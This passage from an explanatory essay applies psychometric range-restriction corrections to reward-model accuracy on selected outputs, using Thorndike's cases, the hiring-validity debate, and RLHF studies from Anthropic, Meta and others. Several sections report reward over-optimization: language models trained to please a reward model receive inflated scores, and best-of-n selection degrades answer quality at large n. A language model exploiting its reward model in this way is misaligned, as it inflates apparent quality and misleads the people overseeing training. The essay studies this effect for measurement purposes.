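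The size of a reward model's overstatement depends on the scale of its scores. Suppose each score equals the output's rating plus an independent error, and the errors vary as much as the ratings do. This also gives R = 0.71 and 75% accuracy. The scores have a standard deviation 1.41 times that of the ratings, so the highest-scoring of 16 outputs appears to be 2.50 rating standard deviations above average but is actually 1.25 above. At every n, half of the selected output's apparent advantage is error.

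With scores of this kind, R² is the fraction of the winner's apparent advantage that is real. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same result for AI systems that propose several changes to themselves, measure each one and keep the best. The paper equates this result with the breeder's equation, which animal breeders use to predict how much of the chosen parents' advantage their offspring will inherit.

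It also shows that overstatement can occur with only one candidate, if the system keeps a change only when it appears to help. Suppose a change makes the system worse by one unit and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. The change will appear to help about 16% of the time. In those cases the measurement is too high by 1.53 units on average, so the harmful change looks like an improvement of about half a unit.

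A developer can correct the overstatement by shrinking the scores toward their average. In the example with R² at 0.5, this means halving each score's distance from the average. Some reward models may not need this correction, because Bradley–Terry training fits score differences to human choices. A lead of two points should then mean an 88% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring output. If this relation holds on held-out pairs of typical outputs and also at high scores, the scores don't overstate the selected output's lead over a typical one.

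The condition about high scores is essential. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model for choosing treatments, using data from random assignment. The model is accurate and calibrated on average, but the treatment it ranks highest yields no benefit. Its errors are concentrated where there are few data, and choosing the highest prediction selects those errors. This problem is more serious than regression to the mean, and multiplying every score by the same number cannot fix it.

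Shrinking the scores toward their average doesn't change the fall in accuracy. If a developer halves every score's distance from the average, every pair of outputs stays in the same order, so the same output still wins. The average score of the best-of-16 winners then matches their average quality, but accuracy on pairs of winners is still 66%.

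## Selection on something other than the score being tested

The best-of-n calculation assumed that the reward model under test also selected the outputs, but a different model often did. Suppose a developer retrains a reward model and tests the new version on outputs from a live product that still uses the old version for best-of-16 selection. Only the old version's scores affected which outputs were selected. The new version's scores also vary less among the selected outputs than among typical ones, but only to the extent that the two versions agree.

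Indirect selection is selection on another variable that correlates with the score being tested. Le and Schmidt consider it normal in hiring and direct selection rare, because employers also weigh recommendation letters and personal impressions, and people choose where to apply.

### Direct and indirect selection of AI outputs

Best-of-n is direct selection, and Case 2 applies, if the developer tests the same reward model that chose the winners. It is indirect selection if a different reward model chose them, even an earlier version of the one being tested.

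Selection by users is usually indirect as well. A chat service might show two answers and keep the one the user picks, or a public data set might consist of answers that people liked enough to share. The users' reasons correlate with a reward model's scores, but nobody recorded those reasons as a number.

Selection formulas don't strictly apply to a language model trained by reinforcement learning, because they describe what happens when some members of a population survive and others don't. The ideal balance between score and drift would count as direct selection, but actual training changes the model's parameters, so two outputs with equal scores can end up with very different probabilities. The trained model may also write outputs that were too rare to appear in any sample from the original model.

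The same complication can affect typical outputs. If a developer samples them from a language model already trained against an older reward model, they skew toward outputs the older reward model scores highly, even though nobody selected among the samples.

### Case 3

Thorndike's Case 3 covers selection on a measured third variable. Let x be the score under test, y the human rating and z the score that did the selecting. Rxy, Rxz and Ryz are their correlations among typical outputs, and u is now the ratio of standard deviations for z. Selection removes a fraction c = 1 − u² of the variance of z. The correlation between x and y among the selected outputs is then:

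r = (Rxy − c × Rxz × Ryz) / √((1 − c × Rxz²) × (1 − c × Ryz²))

Each term comes from the same reasoning as in Case 2. The variable z accounts for a fraction Rxz² of the variance of x, so removing a fraction c of the variance of z removes c × Rxz² of the variance of x. Likewise, the ratings lose c × Ryz² of their variance. The numerator is the covariance of x and y, which loses a fraction c of the part due to z. The formula assumes that x and y are each linearly related to z, with even scatter around the line. If the tested model is also the selecting model, Rxz is 1 and the formula becomes Case 2.

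We use Case 3 upward by putting the correlations among the selected people on the right-hand side and replacing u with 1/u. Le and Schmidt used an equivalent of the downward version to generate data for their simulations.

Suppose that two reward models each have 75% accuracy on typical pairs, so Rxy and Ryz are both 0.71. One of them selects the best of 16 outputs and the developer tests the other. If their scores correlate at 0.8, the calculation is:

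1. For best-of-16, u² is 0.295, so c is 0.705.
2. The numerator is 0.71 − 0.705 × 0.8 × 0.71, or 0.31.
3. Under the square root, (1 − 0.705 × 0.64) × (1 − 0.705 × 0.5) is 0.355, whose root is 0.60.
4. The correlation among winners is 0.31/0.60, or 0.52, which converts to an accuracy of 67%.

The table compares this with two other possibilities. Its last column shows the mistake a developer would make by measuring the spread of the tested model's own scores and applying Case 2.

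| Correlation between the two models' scores | u of the tested scores | Accuracy on winner pairs (Case 3) | Case 2 prediction from that u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (same model) | 0.54 | 66% | 66% |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 67% | 70% |
| 0.5 (independent errors) | 0.91 | 72% | 73% |

The second column of the table only partly explains the third. At a correlation of 0.8, the tested scores keep almost three-quarters of their spread, yet accuracy falls nearly as far as it does under direct selection. A winner with a low tested score usually has other qualities that the selecting model scored highly, and raters tend to like those qualities too, so they rate it better than its tested score suggests.

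Selecting outputs by another model's score also flattens the line that relates ratings to tested scores. A difference of one standard deviation in tested score goes with a difference of 0.71 standard deviations in rating among typical outputs, but only 0.56 among these selected outputs. Selecting on the tested score itself would leave the slope at 0.71. A flatter line on outputs selected by another model therefore does not show that the tested model fails at high scores.

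With independent errors, the two models' scores are related only through the rating, so they correlate at 0.71 × 0.71, or 0.5. A correlation this low is probably too optimistic for real models. Some of what counts as error here is the raters' inconsistency, which neither model can predict, so two models that make separate mistakes about quality would correlate above 0.5, and accuracy would be below 72%. Developers can measure the correlation without hiring raters by scoring the same typical outputs with both models.

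### Comparing a new reward model with the one in use

A comparison on selected outputs puts the model that selected them at a disadvantage. Suppose the developer is deciding whether to replace the old reward model, and asks raters to judge pairs of the old model's best-of-16 winners. The old model agrees with the raters on 66% of pairs. A new model that is equally accurate on typical pairs, but has independent errors, agrees on 72%, so it appears six percentage points better. Once the new model is used for selection, its accuracy on its own winners will also be 66%. By the same formula, a new model with independent errors and only 69% accuracy on typical pairs would tie with the old one in this comparison.

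Psychologists face the same problem when an employer evaluates a new test on people it hired using another test. In *Correction for Range Restriction*, Carretta and Ree (2021) describe an invented company that hires management trainees on a test of mental ability and later gives 81 of them a leadership test. Among these trainees, performance correlates at 0.29 with the ability test and 0.35 with the leadership test. Correcting the ability test by Case 2 and the leadership test by Case 3 raises the correlations to 0.46 and 0.40, making the ability test the better predictor.

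Indirect selection can change a correlation's sign. In Thorndike's aircrew data, selection lowered the validity of the Complex Coordination test from 0.40 to −0.03. Case 2 cannot produce a sign change because it multiplies the original correlation by a positive u, but the numerator in Case 3 can be zero or negative. With the composite's validity of 0.64 and a u of about 0.34, Case 3 gives a validity of zero for Complex Coordination if the test correlated at about 0.7 with the composite. Carretta and Ree treat the negative sign as an artifact of selection.

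A weak reward model can lose all its accuracy above chance in the same way. Suppose it has 63% accuracy on typical pairs and its scores correlate at 0.8 with those of a selecting model that has 75% accuracy. On pairs of best-of-16 winners chosen by the selecting model, the weak model would do no better than guessing. Its scores still carry information about typical outputs, but the selection has already used that information.

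### Several selection variables

Many systems select on more than one criterion. A developer might discard outputs that are too long or that a safety classifier flags, then choose among the rest by reward model score. If a system instead adds several scores together and selects on the total, Case 3 covers it, with the total as z.

For separate selection variables, psychologists use the Pearson–Lawley correction, which the statistician D. N. Lawley published in 1943. It applies the reasoning of Case 3 to all the variables at once:

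1. Among typical outputs, fit an equation that predicts the tested score from all the selection variables together, and another that predicts the rating from them.
2. Assume that selection changes neither the coefficients of these equations nor the variances and covariance of what they leave unexplained.
3. Measure the variances and covariances of the selection variables among the selected outputs, and use the equations to recalculate the correlation between tested score and rating.

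Let B be the matrix of coefficients, V* the covariance matrix of the selection variables after selection, and C the covariance matrix of the unexplained parts. After selection, the covariance matrix of the tested score and the rating is C + BᵀV*B. Like Case 3, the method requires straight-line relations and even scatter. It does not require normal distributions.

Carretta and Ree cite a 1994 check of the method by Held and Foley, who used the enlistment test scores of 147,288 people in the US Navy. Held and Foley simulated selection of varying strictness, down to the top tenth, and corrected the resulting correlations. The multivariate method was generally more accurate than Case 2 or Case 3. All the corrections were less accurate under very strict selection, but every corrected correlation was closer to the true correlation than the uncorrected one was.

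### When nobody measured the selection variable

An employer who hired people on an interviewer's impressions and kept no record of those impressions cannot use Case 3 or Pearson–Lawley. Hunter and Schmidt proposed a correction for this situation in 2004, known as Case IV, and developed it with Le in 2006. It relies on the distinction between a person's score on one occasion and the person's true score, which is the average over many repeated tests.

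An interviewer who never saw the test scores cannot have selected on their random error, so selection must have narrowed the spread of true scores and left the spread of the error unchanged. Suppose the test's reliability (the fraction of the variance in scores that comes from true scores) is 0.70 among applicants, and selection reduces the spread of observed scores to 0.79 of its original value. The spread of true scores must then have fallen to 0.68 of its original value. Case IV removes the effect of measurement error from the correlation and then applies the Case 2 formula to the true scores, with 0.68 as u.

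This works only if the unmeasured variable is related to job performance solely through the ability the test measures. An interviewer who also noticed which applicants were conscientious would violate this assumption. *Revisiting Case IV* (2013) points out that nobody can test the assumption, since the selection variable is unobserved. It also argues that the assumption is hard to meet and that earlier simulations underestimated the bias.

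Le and Schmidt's own simulations show part of that bias. In one set, the true correlation was 0.60 and the employer hired the top tenth of applicants on a variable that correlated at 0.80 with true scores. When the assumption held, Case IV gave 0.60 and Case 2 gave 0.46. When the selection variable's correlation with performance was 1.5 times what the assumption allows, Case IV gave 0.33 and Case 2 gave 0.22. Both of these estimates were far too low, but Case IV was closer to the true value in every condition they tried.

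However, they only tested violations of the assumption in one direction. If the correlation is half as large as the assumption requires, the same equations give 0.79 for Case IV and 0.69 for Case 2. Both are now too high, and Case 2, the older method, is closer to the correct value of 0.60.

Carretta and Ree report that work on Case IV has largely stopped in favor of Case V, which drops the assumption but requires knowing how much the spread of the criterion changed, as well as that of the test. The textbook chapter *Indirect Selection* allows a comparison on real scores from people who took two American admission tests, the SAT and the ACT. Scores on the SAT's mathematics section and the ACT correlated at 0.61 in the whole group, and at 0.49 among people who scored above 600 on the SAT's verbal section. Correcting the lower figure gives 0.57 if selection is assumed to have affected ACT scores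 only through mathematics scores, and 0.69 if it is allowed a separate effect on each. A researcher with only the selected group could not know that the true value lay between these two estimates.

Case IV adds little for reward models. A reward model that always gives the same output the same score has no random error of this kind, so Case IV becomes Case 2. Case IV's assumption also fails in the example of two models with 75% accuracy. The scores there correlate at 0.8, so the assumption would hold only if the selecting model's accuracy were 69%. This is why Case 2 predicted 70% accuracy on winner pairs when the actual accuracy was 67%.

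### The dispute over corrections in hiring research

For decades, psychologists who pooled validity studies of hiring tests also corrected the results for range restriction. In the best-known summary, Schmidt and Hunter (1998) estimated the validity of cognitive ability tests for job performance at 0.51. Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that most such corrections were too large and cut the estimate to 0.31. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) explains the argument without the technical detail.

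Sackett and colleagues accept the formulas but object to the values of u that researchers use in them. In a predictive study, an employer tests applicants and later measures the performance of those it hires, so the researcher can calculate u by comparing the spread of scores in the two groups. In a concurrent study, the researcher tests people who already have the job, usually hired on some basis other than the test, and has no applicants to compare them with. Researchers had taken u from predictive studies and applied it to all studies, about 80% of which were concurrent. Sackett and colleagues think that restriction in concurrent studies is usually small, and that making no correction is better than making one without a sound basis.

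Dropping the ability test from a set of six hiring measures lowers the set's validity from 0.66 to 0.46 under the older estimates, but only from 0.61 to 0.56 under the newer ones.

The size of the restriction depends on how closely the original basis for hiring correlated with the test. If an employer hired the top half of applicants on a variable that correlates at 0.5 with the test, u for the test is 0.92, and correcting for it would raise an observed correlation of 0.25 only to 0.27. *To correct or not to correct for range restriction* (Oh, Mendoza and Le, 2023) replies that u for cognitive ability tests averages around 0.70, which would raise the same correlation to 0.35. An employer that hired the top tenth would get a u of 0.70 only if its basis for hiring correlated at 0.78 with the test.

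Sackett and colleagues find it implausible that correlations above 0.7, combined with such strict hiring, were typical. In reply, Oh and colleagues say that this is an assumption, and that predictive and concurrent studies have found similar validities, which would be surprising if one kind of study had much more restriction than the other. This point is reasonable but not decisive, because other differences between the two kinds of study could hide a difference in restriction. For example, applicants have more reason than employees to try hard on a test.

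Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select on ability even if they never give an ability test. They ask for educational qualifications and hold interviews, both related to ability, and people tend to move into jobs that suit their ability. This makes some range restriction likely in nearly every workplace, but it doesn't establish how much.

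In their reply to critics, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* (2023), Sackett and colleagues say they endorse correction whenever the necessary information exists. In a meta-analysis it usually doesn't, because the original studies seldom report how the employees got their jobs. Without that information, Oh and colleagues would use the spread of scores among applicants nationally, reduced by about 10% because applicants for any one job are more alike. The two groups agree on the mathematics but disagree about what to assume when the records are missing.

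Estimates of the validity of unstructured job interviews can vary widely with that choice. A 1994 meta-analysis that used the correction for direct selection put it at 0.33. Le and Schmidt reanalyzed the same data with Case IV and got 0.41, just below their estimate of 0.44 for structured interviews. Sackett and colleagues give 0.19 for unstructured interviews and 0.42 for structured ones, though newer data may account for some of the difference from the earlier estimates.

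### The preference for upward corrections

An older complaint is that researchers favor corrections that make tests look better. *Predictive validities* (Schonemann and Heene, 2009) examines a report by the GRE's publisher on how well the test predicts graduate school grades. The publisher corrected correlations upward for range restriction, in one case from 0.25 to 0.50. But it declined to correct downward for shrinkage, the tendency of an equation fitted to a small sample to predict worse on new people, because it said the two corrections did not seem compatible.

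Schonemann and Heene add that researchers rarely test the assumptions behind range restriction corrections. One who did, in 1960, found that errors of measurement were not normally distributed and varied more at some levels of ability than at others. Schonemann and Heene would prefer universities to admit a random sample of applicants and see how they do. They were puzzled that nobody had thought of this in the GRE's 70 years, though the Army Air Forces had done much the same with pilots in 1943. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomes the lower estimates from Sackett and colleagues but still calls the use of corrected validities in selection "a dubious practice."

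Carretta and Ree take nearly the opposite view, citing studies in which corrected correlations were on average still too low. Both complaints can be right, because they concern different mistakes about how the sample was selected. Applying Case 2 to indirect selection often corrects too little, and in Le and Schmidt's simulated meta-analyses it gave averages 36 to 45 percent below the true values. Borrowing u from a more strictly selected sample corrects too much, as does comparing a law school's students with everyone who took the admission test nationally when the question is about applicants to that school.

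Blaming range restriction for a reward model's low accuracy on selected outputs is equivalent to making an upward correction. Suppose raters agree with a model on 75% of typical pairs but only 60% of winner pairs. A developer can always find a u that reconciles the two figures, and here it is 0.32. If the developer knows that the same model chose the winners by best-of-16, u should be about 0.54, and range restriction explains a fall only to 66%. Best-of-n would need about 3,000 samples per prompt to bring u down to 0.32. If the outputs came from a data set that doesn't record which model chose them or from how many candidates, the developer cannot rule out that range restriction explains the whole fall.

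## Three reasons why measured accuracy falls

Researchers at the AI company Anthropic measured the fall in accuracy directly in an early study, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022). Their reward models agreed with human raters less often on high-scoring outputs than on typical ones. The researchers gave three possible reasons: high-scoring outputs have similar scores, the training data contain few of them, and better outputs may be harder to judge.

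These reasons involve different problems. Similar scores are a case of range restriction. A shortage of high-quality examples could change the relation between score and quality among selected outputs. Better outputs may also be harder for the reward model, the raters or both to judge.

### Anthropic's measurements

Anthropic paid crowdworkers to chat with its language models. At each turn a crowdworker saw two responses and chose the more helpful one. The researchers used most of these choices to train reward models and held some back for testing.

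One test used only pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and accuracy fell as the threshold rose. The scores came from the tested model itself, so this is direct selection, and range restriction predicts a fall. For a reward model with 74% accuracy on typical pairs, the formula predicts 66% among the top half of responses to a prompt and 62% among the top tenth.

Range restriction alone would cause a smaller fall than the one in Anthropic's test, because the test used one threshold for all prompts. Bradley–Terry training leaves the average score for each prompt arbitrary. A high threshold therefore favors prompts whose responses all score highly, and it barely narrows the range of scores within each one.

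In another test, the researchers took their final reward model and measured its accuracy on responses from three sources.

| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons collected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Language model without selection by score | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 70% |
| Language models trained by reinforcement learning | 22,000 | 67% |

Rejection sampling is another name for best-of-n, and n was usually 16. An early reward model, trained only on comparisons from the first source, selected the responses. The responses in the last row came from a series of language models that Anthropic updated about once a week for five weeks.

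Anthropic normally held out 5% of comparisons for testing. At that rate, the drop from 74% to 70% is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The further drop to 67% is a little under two standard errors.

### Similar scores

Bai and colleagues concluded from these figures that responses become harder to tell apart as their quality rises. Before accepting this, we should work out how much of the fall in accuracy a narrower range of scores would cause.

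If the tested model had chosen the winners itself, best-of-16 selection should have lowered its accuracy from 74% to about 65%. If an equally accurate model with independent errors had chosen them, the tested model's accuracy should have fallen to about 71%. The observed accuracy of 70% lies between these figures, so range restriction could account for the whole drop.

Range restriction alone predicts an accuracy of exactly 70% only if the two reward models' scores correlate at about 0.52 on typical responses. Independent errors would give a correlation of 0.47. The real correlation was probably higher than either, because both models learned from the same early comparisons. At a correlation of 0.8, range restriction alone would predict 66%, so accuracy fell less than we might expect.

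Several features of the data could have made the fall in accuracy smaller. For example, the tested model had trained on comparisons of best-of-n responses, which should have reduced any shortage of high-quality examples. We would need the accuracy of a model trained only on unselected responses to know how much this helped.

The number of samples also varied, and the two responses in a pair could come from different models. A pair with a best-of-16 winner and an unselected response is easy to judge because the scores are usually far apart. Under the same assumptions as the 65% prediction, the reward model would get about 84% of such pairs right. If they made up a quarter of the test set, predicted accuracy would rise from 65% to 70%.

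Anthropic also discarded comparisons in which the crowdworker reported only the weakest preference. Such near-ties are probably more common between two selected responses than between two typical ones, so discarding them would raise measured accuracy more on the selected responses.

A changed relation could therefore have lowered accuracy while these features raised it. The measurement shows only that we don't need a changed relation to explain a drop of four percentage points.

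The 67% on the last group is harder to interpret because the selection formulas don't strictly apply to reinforcement learning. Range restriction would explain it if the spread of scores for each prompt had shrunk to 63% of its original value. Some narrowing is likely. Bai and colleagues note that reinforcement learning tends to make a language model's outputs less varied, which is partly why they collected responses from several versions at once. In one training run in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), 94% of the trained language model's outputs began with the same line.

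Anthropic's best-of-n results also fit the idea that the reward model still worked among high-scoring responses. Crowdworkers compared systems that used 1, 4, 16 and 64 samples, and the systems with more samples clearly did better. Selecting by score was still improving the responses at 64 samples, as it should if only the range of scores has narrowed. These results don't rule out that the same increase in score meant a smaller gain in quality at the top than elsewhere.

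### Few high-quality examples

Few typical outputs are excellent, so a reward model trained on them has little opportunity to learn what separates an excellent answer from a good one. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes why this is hard to fix. Sampling enough excellent outputs from the language model itself is very inefficient. Stronger language models can supply them more easily, but a reward model trained on these may learn superficial features of the stronger models' writing.

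As a result, a one-point lead probably means less at high scores than among typical outputs. That would violate the assumptions of a straight line and even scatter, and accuracy would fall further than the formulas predict.

Bai and colleagues found signs of this in an experiment with two reward models. They split their comparisons in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then used reinforcement learning to train a language model to score highly with one of them, and used the other to check its progress. The two scores agreed closely at first, but later in training the reward model being optimized gave higher scores than the other. The gap appeared later with larger reward models.

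Regression to the mean can't easily explain a gap that opens only late in training. If two scores have a fixed linear relation, selecting on one raises the other by a constant proportion of the gain, so the gap should open from the start. The late gap suggests that the reward model became less reliable as the outputs changed. However, the experiment compared two reward models without using raters, and Bai and colleagues point out that both models could share the same weaknesses.

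Missing training examples can reduce accuracy even when nobody selects outputs by score. In *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, Kutalev and Markoff (2024) trained a reward model on responses from several language models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama and Mistral, then tested it on pairs of responses from their own language model. The reward model agreed with human raters on 56% of the pairs, barely better than guessing.

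A later version of their reward model relied on length, which became a worse guide to quality when the source of the outputs changed. When raters preferred the shorter of two summaries, the reward model agreed with them 59% of the time on held-out pairs from its training dataset, but only 34% of the time on summaries from the researchers' own language model.

*A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (2023) found that reward model accuracy fell with both unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses. With unfamiliar prompts, the probabilities implied by the scores stayed about as reliable as before. The reward model became overconfident on responses that differed moderately from the training data, but its probabilities were very reliable on responses that differed greatly. Best-of-n winners come from the same language model as typical outputs, so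 they are more likely to differ moderately from the training data than greatly.

### Outputs that are harder to judge

Two good answers to a question can be harder to compare than two poor ones because they may differ only in a subtle mistake. A reward model can miss that mistake even if it was trained on many good answers. Bai and colleagues suggest that comparing more sophisticated responses may require a more capable model.

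In an example their researchers wrote by hand, someone asks how American presidential elections work. One response admits to not knowing, and the other gives a detailed explanation with several errors. The researchers considered the honest response better, but the reward models scored the detailed one much higher. The example is unlike the model-written responses in the training data, which may also have affected the scores.

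Human raters miss mistakes too. Anthropic didn't expect its crowdworkers to check facts, and they often preferred responses with broken web links. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers' choices only about 63% of the time. If raters choose inconsistently between good responses, even a perfect reward model can't predict every choice.

Difficulty is easy to confuse with range restriction because outputs of similar quality are hard to compare at any level of quality. Similarity strongly affected the accuracy of the reward models that Meta built for Llama 2, a family of language models from 2023. Meta asked raters how much better their chosen response was. The helpfulness model matched 81% of the choices that raters called significantly better, but only 55% of those that they called negligibly better or were unsure about. Similarity would lower accuracy for two poor responses as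 well as for two good ones. If high-quality outputs are harder to judge, accuracy will be lower for them even when the difference in quality is the same.

### Evidence that would separate the causes

The simplest way to check whether range restriction explains the whole drop is to compare accuracy on typical pairs and winner pairs with the same score gap. Range restriction alone leaves accuracy at a given gap unchanged. The reward model with 75% accuracy overall was right on 76% of pairs whose scores were one standard deviation apart. If it were right on only 65% of winner pairs with that gap, something besides range restriction would be lowering its accuracy.

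| Cause of the fall | Accuracy on pairs with the same score gap | What should help on selected outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower range of scores | Unchanged | A better reward model in general; nothing is wrong specifically at high scores |
| Few high-quality examples | Lower | New training labels for selected outputs |
| Outputs too hard for the reward model | Lower | A more capable reward model, more than new labels |
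| Outputs too hard for the raters | Lower | More careful or better-qualified raters |

The comparison works only if the tested reward model selected the outputs, because selection by another model also flattens the line relating ratings to the tested model's scores. Anthropic's 70% comes from outputs selected by another model. The threshold test suits this comparison better because it selects on the tested model's own scores.

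New labels can help show whether accuracy falls because the reward model has seen too few selected outputs or because those outputs are hard to judge. If retraining on selected outputs raises accuracy on other selected outputs more than retraining on the same number of additional typical outputs, the model had too few selected examples. The comparison is needed because any extra data may help. If neither set of labels helps but a larger reward model does, the original model was probably not capable enough. Greater disagreement between raters on selected outputs suggests that they find those outputs hard to judge, although some extra disagreement is normal when outputs are closer in quality.

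More than one cause can operate at once. A developer can use the formulas to estimate how much of the fall comes from the narrower range, then apply these tests to the rest.

### Predicted gains that raters did not see

Anthropic also compared the improvement its reward model predicted with the improvement raters saw. During reinforcement learning, the researchers saved versions of the language model and asked crowdworkers to compare them. They converted the results into Elo ratings, where a 400-point lead means winning about 91% of the time. They then calculated the Elo ratings the reward model predicted.

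The versions improved according to the crowdworkers, but by much less than the reward model predicted. Bai and colleagues suggested three contributing factors:

1. The conversations were different. In the reward model's test, the language model wrote one response at the end of a conversation that other models had produced. In the crowdworkers' test, the versions under comparison wrote every response in the conversation.
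2. Gains in score may not add up. If response A leads B by two points and B leads C by two points, raters may prefer A to C less strongly than a four-point lead implies.
3. The reward model may overrate outputs from a language model trained to please it.

Bai and colleagues measured the effect of the conversations by applying the reward model to the same conversations that the crowdworkers had judged. The predicted gains were then much closer to the crowdworkers' ratings. The researchers say the difference in conversations explains a significant proportion of the gap, but they don't give an exact share.

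They also calculated Elo ratings from which response the reward model preferred in each pair, instead of from its scores. This made little difference. The reward model's choices also favored the later versions more often than the crowdworkers' choices did, so its scores were not just exaggerating the size of improvements it had otherwise judged correctly.

The difference in conversations is separate from all three explanations of lower accuracy because it concerns the prompts. It could make a prediction misleading even if the reward model worked equally well at every score. A developer who compares accuracy on typical and selected outputs should therefore use the same prompts for both.

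The remaining gap is consistent with a changed relation, but regression to the mean could also produce some of it.

### Fresh labels from newer models

Bai and colleagues thought that their reward models became unreliable at high scores because there was too little data in that range. To collect more, they trained the best language model they could, asked crowdworkers to compare its responses, and added these comparisons to the training data. They then trained a new reward model and a new language model, and repeated the process.

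To test the remedy, they trained two language models with the same settings but different reward models. The first reward model was trained on about 44,000 comparisons of unselected responses, and the second on the same number of comparisons, divided equally among the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the language model trained with the second reward model.

Because the number of comparisons was equal, this result supports the idea that a reward model learns something from high-quality examples that it doesn't learn from typical ones. The evidence is indirect, since the experiment measured the quality of the language models instead of the reward models' accuracy on selected outputs. Bai and colleagues also believe their crowdworkers probably got better during the project. If so, the newer comparisons had better labels as well as better responses.

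*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) warned that a reward model trained on one language model's outputs would have to score very different outputs after reinforcement learning. Its remedy was to keep collecting human labels during training and retrain the reward model 19 times. The new labels were important for summarization but unnecessary for simpler style changes.

Meta adopted a similar practice for Llama 2. Its developers, citing earlier work, warned that a reward model can quickly lose accuracy if it isn't trained on outputs from the newest language model. They collected more than a million human comparisons in weekly batches, and gathered new ones from the latest versions before each round of training. Over five rounds they saw no sign that the reward model's scores were diverging from human preferences. They suggested that the regular updates might be the reason,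 but they had no run without updates for comparison.

Singhal, Lambert and colleagues (2024) did make that comparison in *D2PO*, mostly in artificial tasks. In one task, the language model had to use as many of 30 common words as possible in a 50-word text. A program could calculate the exact score, so inconsistent raters could not affect the results.

They first kept the reward model fixed while the language model trained. In most tasks, its accuracy on pairs of the language model's current outputs fell, at some points to about 50%. Range restriction alone would rarely cause such a large fall. To reduce accuracy from 75% to 52%, for example, it would have to shrink the spread of scores to 6% of its original value, which would require nearly identical outputs.

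Singhal and colleagues then updated the reward model during training with a few thousand new labels. Its accuracy stayed above chance and sometimes increased. They also tested the original reward model on the same pairs of outputs, and it was often less accurate. Because the pairs were the same, similarity between the outputs can't explain the difference.

This is good evidence that the original reward model lacked relevant examples. But the updated model had also seen more examples in total, which may explain part of its advantage. In a more realistic chat task, where another reward model supplied the correct answers, updating helped less, and mainly early in training.

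### Recent measurements

Few published studies measure how often a reward model agrees with human raters on pairs of best-of-n winners or on outputs from late in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's 2022 figures are still among the most direct. Newer studies usually replace the raters with an answer key or another AI model, which is cheaper but doesn't capture how hard people find it to judge good outputs. For example, Zhang and colleagues used a language model's preferences to compare accuracy on high- and low-reward pairs.

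*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) tested a reward model that estimated the probability that an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. The paper compared these estimates with the answer key for 25,600 answers that a language model wrote over the course of its training. The average error was 7.4 percentage points, about half that of a comparable AI judge, and the paper found no sign that the reward model became less reliable as training went on.

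The test was fairly mild. The language model's accuracy on a standard set of problems rose only from 72% to 77%, so its answers may not have changed much. In a separate run on problems that the original language model usually failed, the reward model assigned answers an average probability of 28% of being correct, but only 17% of them were correct. Agnihotri and Kapoor work for the company that built the reward model.

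*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* compared versions of a reward model that writes out its reasoning before giving a judgement. Training with a version that had 79.2% accuracy on ordinary test data produced a better language model than training with a later version that had higher accuracy. Higher accuracy on that data therefore didn't reliably predict better training results, but this comparison doesn't identify the cause.

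*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) measures the quality of the selected outputs, using a reward model to choose among up to 512 answers to school mathematics problems. The share of correct choices peaked at 79.3%, then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On harder reasoning problems, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. A narrower range of scores can't make the selected answers worse, so in these cases the relation between score and quality must have changed.

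Such reversals may be uncommon with fewer samples. Gui and colleagues examined public sets of 32 responses per prompt, covering five tasks and many reward models. They found only a few cases in which selecting from more responses lowered the share of correct choices, all involving writing code.

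## When the relation between score and quality changes at high scores

The Case 2 formula assumes that the relation between score and quality is a straight line, with the same scatter around it at every score. Both assumptions can hold for typical outputs and fail for selected ones, because selected outputs have scores that typical outputs rarely reach. Half of all best-of-16 winners score more than 1.7 standard deviations above average, compared with about 4% of typical outputs.

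### What each failure does to a prediction

For the reward model with 75% accuracy in the earlier examples, average quality rises by 0.71 standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, and the quality of individual outputs varies around that average with a standard deviation of 0.71. The table shows what happens if this relation holds at ordinary scores but changes at high ones. The third column is the accuracy a developer would predict by applying the tangent rule to the second column, with u = 0.54. The last column is the average quality gained by going from 16 samples to 64.

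| What changes at high scores | Accuracy on typical pairs | Predicted on best-of-16 winner pairs | Actual on winner pairs | Quality gained from 16 to 64 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% | 66% | 66% | 0.41 |
| Slope halves above a score of 1 | 74% | 65% | 59% | 0.21 |
| Scatter doubles above 1 | 73% | 64% | 59% | 0.41 |
| Scatter halves above 1 | 76% | 67% | 75% | 0.41 |
| Slope reverses above 1.5 | 73% | 64% | 43% | −0.27 |

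Accuracy on typical pairs barely distinguishes the five cases. With a thousand rated pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 percentage points, so a developer could easily measure 74% for any of them. Accuracy on winner pairs, however, ranges from 43% to 75%.

Halving the slope and doubling the scatter lower accuracy by the same amount here, but they call for different decisions. With half the slope, extra samples add half as much quality as before. Doubling the scatter makes each choice less certain, but average quality at each score still follows the straight line, so stricter selection improves average quality as much as before.

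In the last case, quality falls as score rises among outputs scoring above 1.5. The reward model then does worse than guessing on pairs of winners. Best-of-4 improves average quality by 0.61 standard deviations over a typical output, best-of-16 by 0.77, and best-of-64 by 0.50.

Halving the scatter has the opposite effect, as in the shop whose correlation rose after it hired only the top scorers. A developer who saw 75% accuracy on both typical and selected pairs might wrongly conclude that selection had not narrowed the range of scores. The range had narrowed, but a more predictable relation between score and quality offset the loss of accuracy.

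### Gross's condition

Gross (1982), in *Relaxing the Assumptions Underlying Corrections for Restriction of Range*, showed that the formula can hold even when both assumptions are false, with a curved relation and uneven scatter, and gave a simple condition for when it does.

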